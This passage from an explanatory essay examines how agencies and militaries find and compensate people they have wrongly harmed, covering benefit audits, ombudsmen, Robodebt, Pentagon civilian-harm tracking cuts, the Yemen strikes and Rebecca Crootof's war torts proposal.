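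American unemployment insurance has a permanent audit of denied claims. Since 2001, states have had to investigate random samples, normally 150 a year for each of three types of denial. Investigators check the facts with claimants and employers. If 10% of 150 sampled denials were wrong, the margin of error would be about 4.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. The sample includes people who accepted their denial without appealing, but not people who never applied.

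### Ombudsmen, auditors and legal aid

An ombudsman is an official, independent of the agency, who investigates complaints and can often start an inquiry without one. In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose childcare benefit the tax authority had stopped, and urged it to compensate them. Parliament's inquiry reported more than three years later. Ombudsmen can usually only recommend changes, so an agency can put off acting until people stop paying attention.

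Ombudsmen depend on what officials tell them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and criticised how the scheme treated people, but did not conclude that its debts were unlawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

Auditors choose what to examine, so they don't need a complainant. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government used and found that only three met its basic requirements. An audit like this can show that nobody is checking a system for bias, but the auditors would have to visit families to learn which ones it had wronged.

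Legal-aid lawyers start with a client who has lost something. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service in Australia, challenged Robodebt on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, but the government cancelled her debt before the court could rule on how it was calculated. The lawyers then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato, and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. One client's case can therefore help hundreds of thousands of people, but an agency can also protect its system from a ruling by dropping its claim against that client.

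Legal Aid of Arkansas sued after software cut disabled people's home care hours. During the litigation, its lawyers discovered that the software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. All these clients knew that the state had taken something from them, but a lawyer would have to find the drought-stricken family first, and might then have no court to go to, since UN agencies, for example, are generally immune from lawsuits.

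### How an army learns whom it has hurt

Civilian-harm tracking means collecting reports of deaths, injuries and damage, matching them with military operations and recording the causes. In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to do this consistently. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the plan was a response to a New York Times investigation of American airstrikes and to a 2021 missile strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives.

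Congress then required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Center was meant to train staff, collect data and lessons from past strikes, and advise the regional commands that fight wars. Its experts also helped commands map where civilians lived before an attack. Teams at the commands usually decided whether a particular strike had killed civilians, with the Center's help.

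The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes how the US military assesses reports of civilian harm. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) These reports come from troops and aircrews, journalists, social media, charities and private individuals. An assessment team first checks whether American forces were operating near the reported place at that time. If they were, people who had no direct part in the strike assess whether it "more likely than not" hurt civilians. They can use intelligence, strike footage, public sources and interviews.

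The team needs a date, a time, a specific location and some reason to suspect American forces before it can start an assessment. A family that has just lost its house may know the first three but not whose aircraft dropped the bomb. The family also has to know where to send the information. Africa Command has a public reporting portal, but Southern Command had no way to receive evidence when Airwars tried to submit some about strikes on Venezuela, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon referred Airwars to the Center instead.

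Airwars, based in Britain, can do this work for families who don't know how. Its researchers search local news and social media in the local languages, archive what they find and try to locate each strike. They record a minimum and maximum number of deaths and grade the evidence. For example, a single source counts as weak, while two or more credible sources and a known military operation nearby make a stronger case. Airwars also flags incidents where the sources disagree about who was responsible.

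This method can reach people who never contact an army, but only if somebody posts or publishes something about them. ProPublica notes that an internet blackout and dangerous conditions made deaths in Iran hard to verify. An isolated house beside a warehouse might not appear in any source. Monitors have information that armies need, but they can't see an army's strike logs, so they may blame the wrong air force.

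Africa Command corrected its record of an airstrike in Somalia after civil society organisations gave it new information. The command had already acknowledged that the strike, near El Burr on 1 April 2018, killed a woman and a child. With the new information, it re-examined the footage and interviewed more people. In 2025, seven years after the strike, it concluded that a teenage boy had also been killed.

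### Three strikes in Yemen

The American air campaign in Yemen in the spring of 2025 tested the system on a larger scale. By 1 February 2026 Central Command had concluded that three strikes killed 153 civilians and injured 243. One of the strikes, near Saada, killed 68 people. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) identifies the site as a detention centre for migrants.

Outside counts for the campaign are higher. The Yemen Data Project recorded at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured, while Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 deaths. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) reports 213 killed and 363 injured, but for a longer period beginning in December 2023. The gap may narrow, since Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents, all of which it had learned of from non-governmental organisations.

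The military had no safe access to the sites of the three strikes, so it relied on intelligence, images and public sources instead of visiting them or interviewing witnesses. This evidence was enough to establish that many civilians had died. Two of the strikes killed dozens of people each. The third, in the capital, Sanaa, killed five, so remote methods can reveal smaller incidents too. They are less likely to do so in an isolated place where nobody publishes a report.

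An assessment also depends on who counts as a civilian. American forces killed more than 120 people in 2025 in attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, The Intercept reports. The administration called them "narcoterrorists", and the annual report lists no civilian casualties from those operations. If a military uses the same label to justify a strike and to assess it afterwards, the assessment can't reveal that the label was wrong. Similarly, if Lavender wrongly listed a man, an army could still record him as a dead militant.

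### The cuts to civilian-harm tracking

By the time the Pentagon was assessing the strikes in Yemen, it had dismantled much of the system for doing so.

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the Center | About 40 in January 2025 | 9 by the end of September 2025 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | 10 | 1 |
| Shared database of civilian harm | Planned to open in October 2025 | Cancelled before it opened |
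| Steering committee of senior officials | Seven meetings by December 2024 | No further meetings by September 2025 |

The 2022 plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. In a May evaluation, the department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that the department had not fully implemented any of the objectives by the September 2025 deadline. The inspector general warned that the department might be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires.

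The cuts were only one cause. Hiring had been slow, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The Army had completed three of five planned test versions of the harm-tracking database that the Pentagon reportedly abandoned, but users found the platform unusable. Cancelling it therefore ended an attempt to fix the database rather than removing a working tool.

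Wes Bryant, who used to lead harm assessments at the Center, told The Intercept that the inspector general's evaluation was "completely whitewashed" and that the Center had become "a shell on paper" (*Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*, 2026). Bryant was forced out after criticising the cuts, so he has a stake in the dispute, but he also knew the programme from the inside.

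The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes the changes more mildly, as a realignment of priorities and resources. It says the Center kept its critical skills and made progress in every area the law requires. It puts the staff reduction at about two-thirds, although a fall from 40 people to nine is more than three-quarters. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm and obeying the law.

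Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that the department already complied because it had appointed the senior official the law requires and still employed full-time staff at the Center. The inspector general rejected this because the law also assigns that official and the Center specific work. The inspector general's reading is more convincing, since nine people can't readily collect data, train staff and advise every command during several campaigns.

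### Can AI replace the missing staff?

As its staff shrank, the Center turned to AI. It built a layer of information about civilians for Maven, the targeting software used in Iran, and a prototype assistant that answers questions using the Center's guidance. With the assistant, staff in an Army exercise needed 97% less time to validate information about the civilian environment.

That could be valuable before a strike, if it helps an officer notice a school or the house beside a warehouse. But the exercise did not involve assessing whom a real strike had killed, although some press accounts could give that impression. The department published no accuracy figures. An assistant can search records quickly, but it can't discover that a family has moved into a house if nobody recorded the move.

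AI could help more with the backlog by translating witnesses' posts, grouping reports of the same incident and matching them with strike logs. People would still have to speak to survivors and decide which sources to trust. In 2025 the Center advised Central Command on how to judge the reliability of local organisations in Yemen, work that depends on knowing the country.

### One investigation

On 14 May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators that he had "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in Iran. That investigation concerned the school in Minab. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about published reports that strikes had hit 22 schools and several hospitals. Cooper replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that." By then, Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents of civilian harm in the war.

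The two figures measure different things. Israel was also bombing Iran, so American forces did not cause all 300 incidents, and a formal investigation goes further than an ordinary assessment. But Cooper also said that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of, which is hard to believe after so many strikes and suggests that Central Command had not looked carefully.

Cooper returned to Congress five days later and said he had spent the weekend reviewing the reports with his team, and that only the Minab strike matched an American attack, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. A weekend is a short time to assess dozens of incidents. A letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026) had already cited a New York Times analysis that an American missile hit a school and sports hall in Lamerd, killing at least 21 people. The letter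 asked how many reports of harm the department had received and assessed. In July, Central Command told The Intercept that it had no updates on its investigations.

Former members of the programme told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a larger staff would have prevented any of these deaths. Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. But when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders about cutting the programme in early 2025, none chose to eliminate it, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

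The programme had cost around $80 million a year across all the commands. In April 2026 Colby proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff, who would help with investigations and payments to victims. It is unclear whether Hegseth has approved the proposal. Allam and Rose (2026) report in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September meeting of a multinational civilian protection group it had helped to found.

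### Back-payment and compensation for benefits

When an agency wrongly takes money from people, its own records can show whom to repay. In 2020 Australia's government announced that it would refund A$721 million collected through about 470,000 Robodebt debts. Officials identified the debts, so people did not have to prove that theirs were unlawful.

The Dutch government relied more on parents to come forward. Those who registered and qualified as victims of the childcare benefit scandal received at least €30,000. A flat sum spares families from documenting every loss, which matters if they lost their papers when they lost their homes. But it overpays some families and falls far short for others, who then have to apply for more and wait. Parents who had moved abroad, or who distrusted the tax authority too much to contact it again, could easily miss out.

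Wrongly withheld benefits are harder to repay. If a state discovers that its own mistake caused a household to lose SNAP benefits, federal rules require it to restore them, generally up to a limit of 12 months of benefits, even if the household has not asked. A state could use its samples of denied cases to find such households, but it has no case to reopen for a family that never applied.

To help the drought-stricken family, the agency would need a rule that it pays any eligible household it finds, even one that never applied. A reserve kept for successful complaints could also pay for families found through field visits. The agency would then have to be fair to the thousands of similar families that nobody visited, which is a reason to spend the money first on searching for the same error elsewhere. Late food money can't undo a season of hunger, so compensation might have to cover debts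 the family took on or animals it sold to survive.

### Condolence payments in war

Armies sometimes pay civilians they have hurt without accepting legal responsibility. The United States calls these ex gratia payments, meaning payments made as a favour. Defense Department rules describe them as expressions of condolence or goodwill that the law does not require. They are not admissions of wrongdoing or meant to compensate a family for its loss. After an American gunship attacked the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the United States offered the families of the dead $6,000 each.

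Commanders decide whether a payment is appropriate and consistent with the mission. They decided against paying for any of the three strikes in Yemen, and the Pentagon gave no reasons in its annual report. It made one such payment in 2021 and none in 2022 (The Nation, 2024). Lack of money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Congress authorised up to $3 million a year when it created the current scheme.

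A family in enemy territory may have no office to visit and may be afraid to contact the army that bombed them. To reach them, the army would have to start from its own assessments and ask a neutral organisation to find the survivors and deliver compensation. It could pay after the war if the area is too dangerous now. Some families will refuse, because accepting a few thousand dollars can feel like agreeing to a price for their child's death.

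The United States also has a Foreign Claims Act, which lets people abroad claim compensation for damage caused by US forces, except in combat. A farmer whose car was hit by an army lorry may therefore have a better claim than the family beside the warehouse.

### Rebecca Crootof's war torts

A tort is a wrong for which someone can owe compensation without having committed a crime. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, first proposed "war torts" in 2016 for autonomous weapons, which might kill civilians without anyone intending it. In *War Torts* (2022) she extends the idea to armed conflict in general. States would pay for civilian harm they caused, whether or not the attack was lawful.

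This would fill a gap in existing law. If the officer took every feasible precaution and the expected harm was not excessive, the strike on the warehouse could be lawful even though it killed the family next door, and nobody would then owe the survivors anything. If the strike was unlawful, the attacking state would owe reparations, but the survivors would usually have no court in which to claim them.

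Many countries already apply a similar rule to dangerous work in peacetime. A company that uses explosives may have to pay for a neighbour's broken wall even if it was careful, because it chose to create the risk and can bear the cost more easily. Under war torts, the family would only have to show that the state's attack had harmed them. They would not have to find out what the targeting system calculated or whether the officer read the file.

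That can still be a lot to ask of people in a war zone, especially when several air forces are bombing the same area. For a scheme to work, states would need to disclose where and when they struck, and to accept evidence from monitors like Airwars. The scheme would also have to let someone else file a claim for people who are dead, displaced or unaware of their rights.

The United Nations Compensation Commission, which handled losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, shows that large numbers of people can be compensated after they are harmed. Governments filed claims in bulk for their people, and UN agencies filed for Palestinians and others who had no government to represent them. People with serious injuries or a death in the family could receive small fixed sums on simple evidence. The commission eventually paid $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. But Iraq had lost the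 war, the Security Council had declared it liable, and the money came from its oil exports. A powerful state that has not been defeated would have to agree to pay.

The most serious practical objection to war torts is that few states are likely to accept them voluntarily. Critics can also argue that payment would turn civilian deaths into a business expense. Five payments of $6,000 come to $30,000, a tiny part of the cost of a cruise missile, so sums that small would do little to make a rich army more careful. Larger payments might, but they would also give an enemy a reason to invent casualties or place its forces among civilians. Independent verification could limit false claims. An enemy already has a reason to place its forces among civilians, because it can use civilian deaths as propaganda whether or not anybody pays.

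A state could also adopt part of the idea on its own by promising to pay for civilian deaths that its own assessments confirm. This would help the families of the 153 people in Yemen sooner than a treaty would, but it would give the state a financial reason to confirm fewer deaths. Someone outside the army would therefore need to be able to reopen its findings, as the civil society groups did in Somalia.
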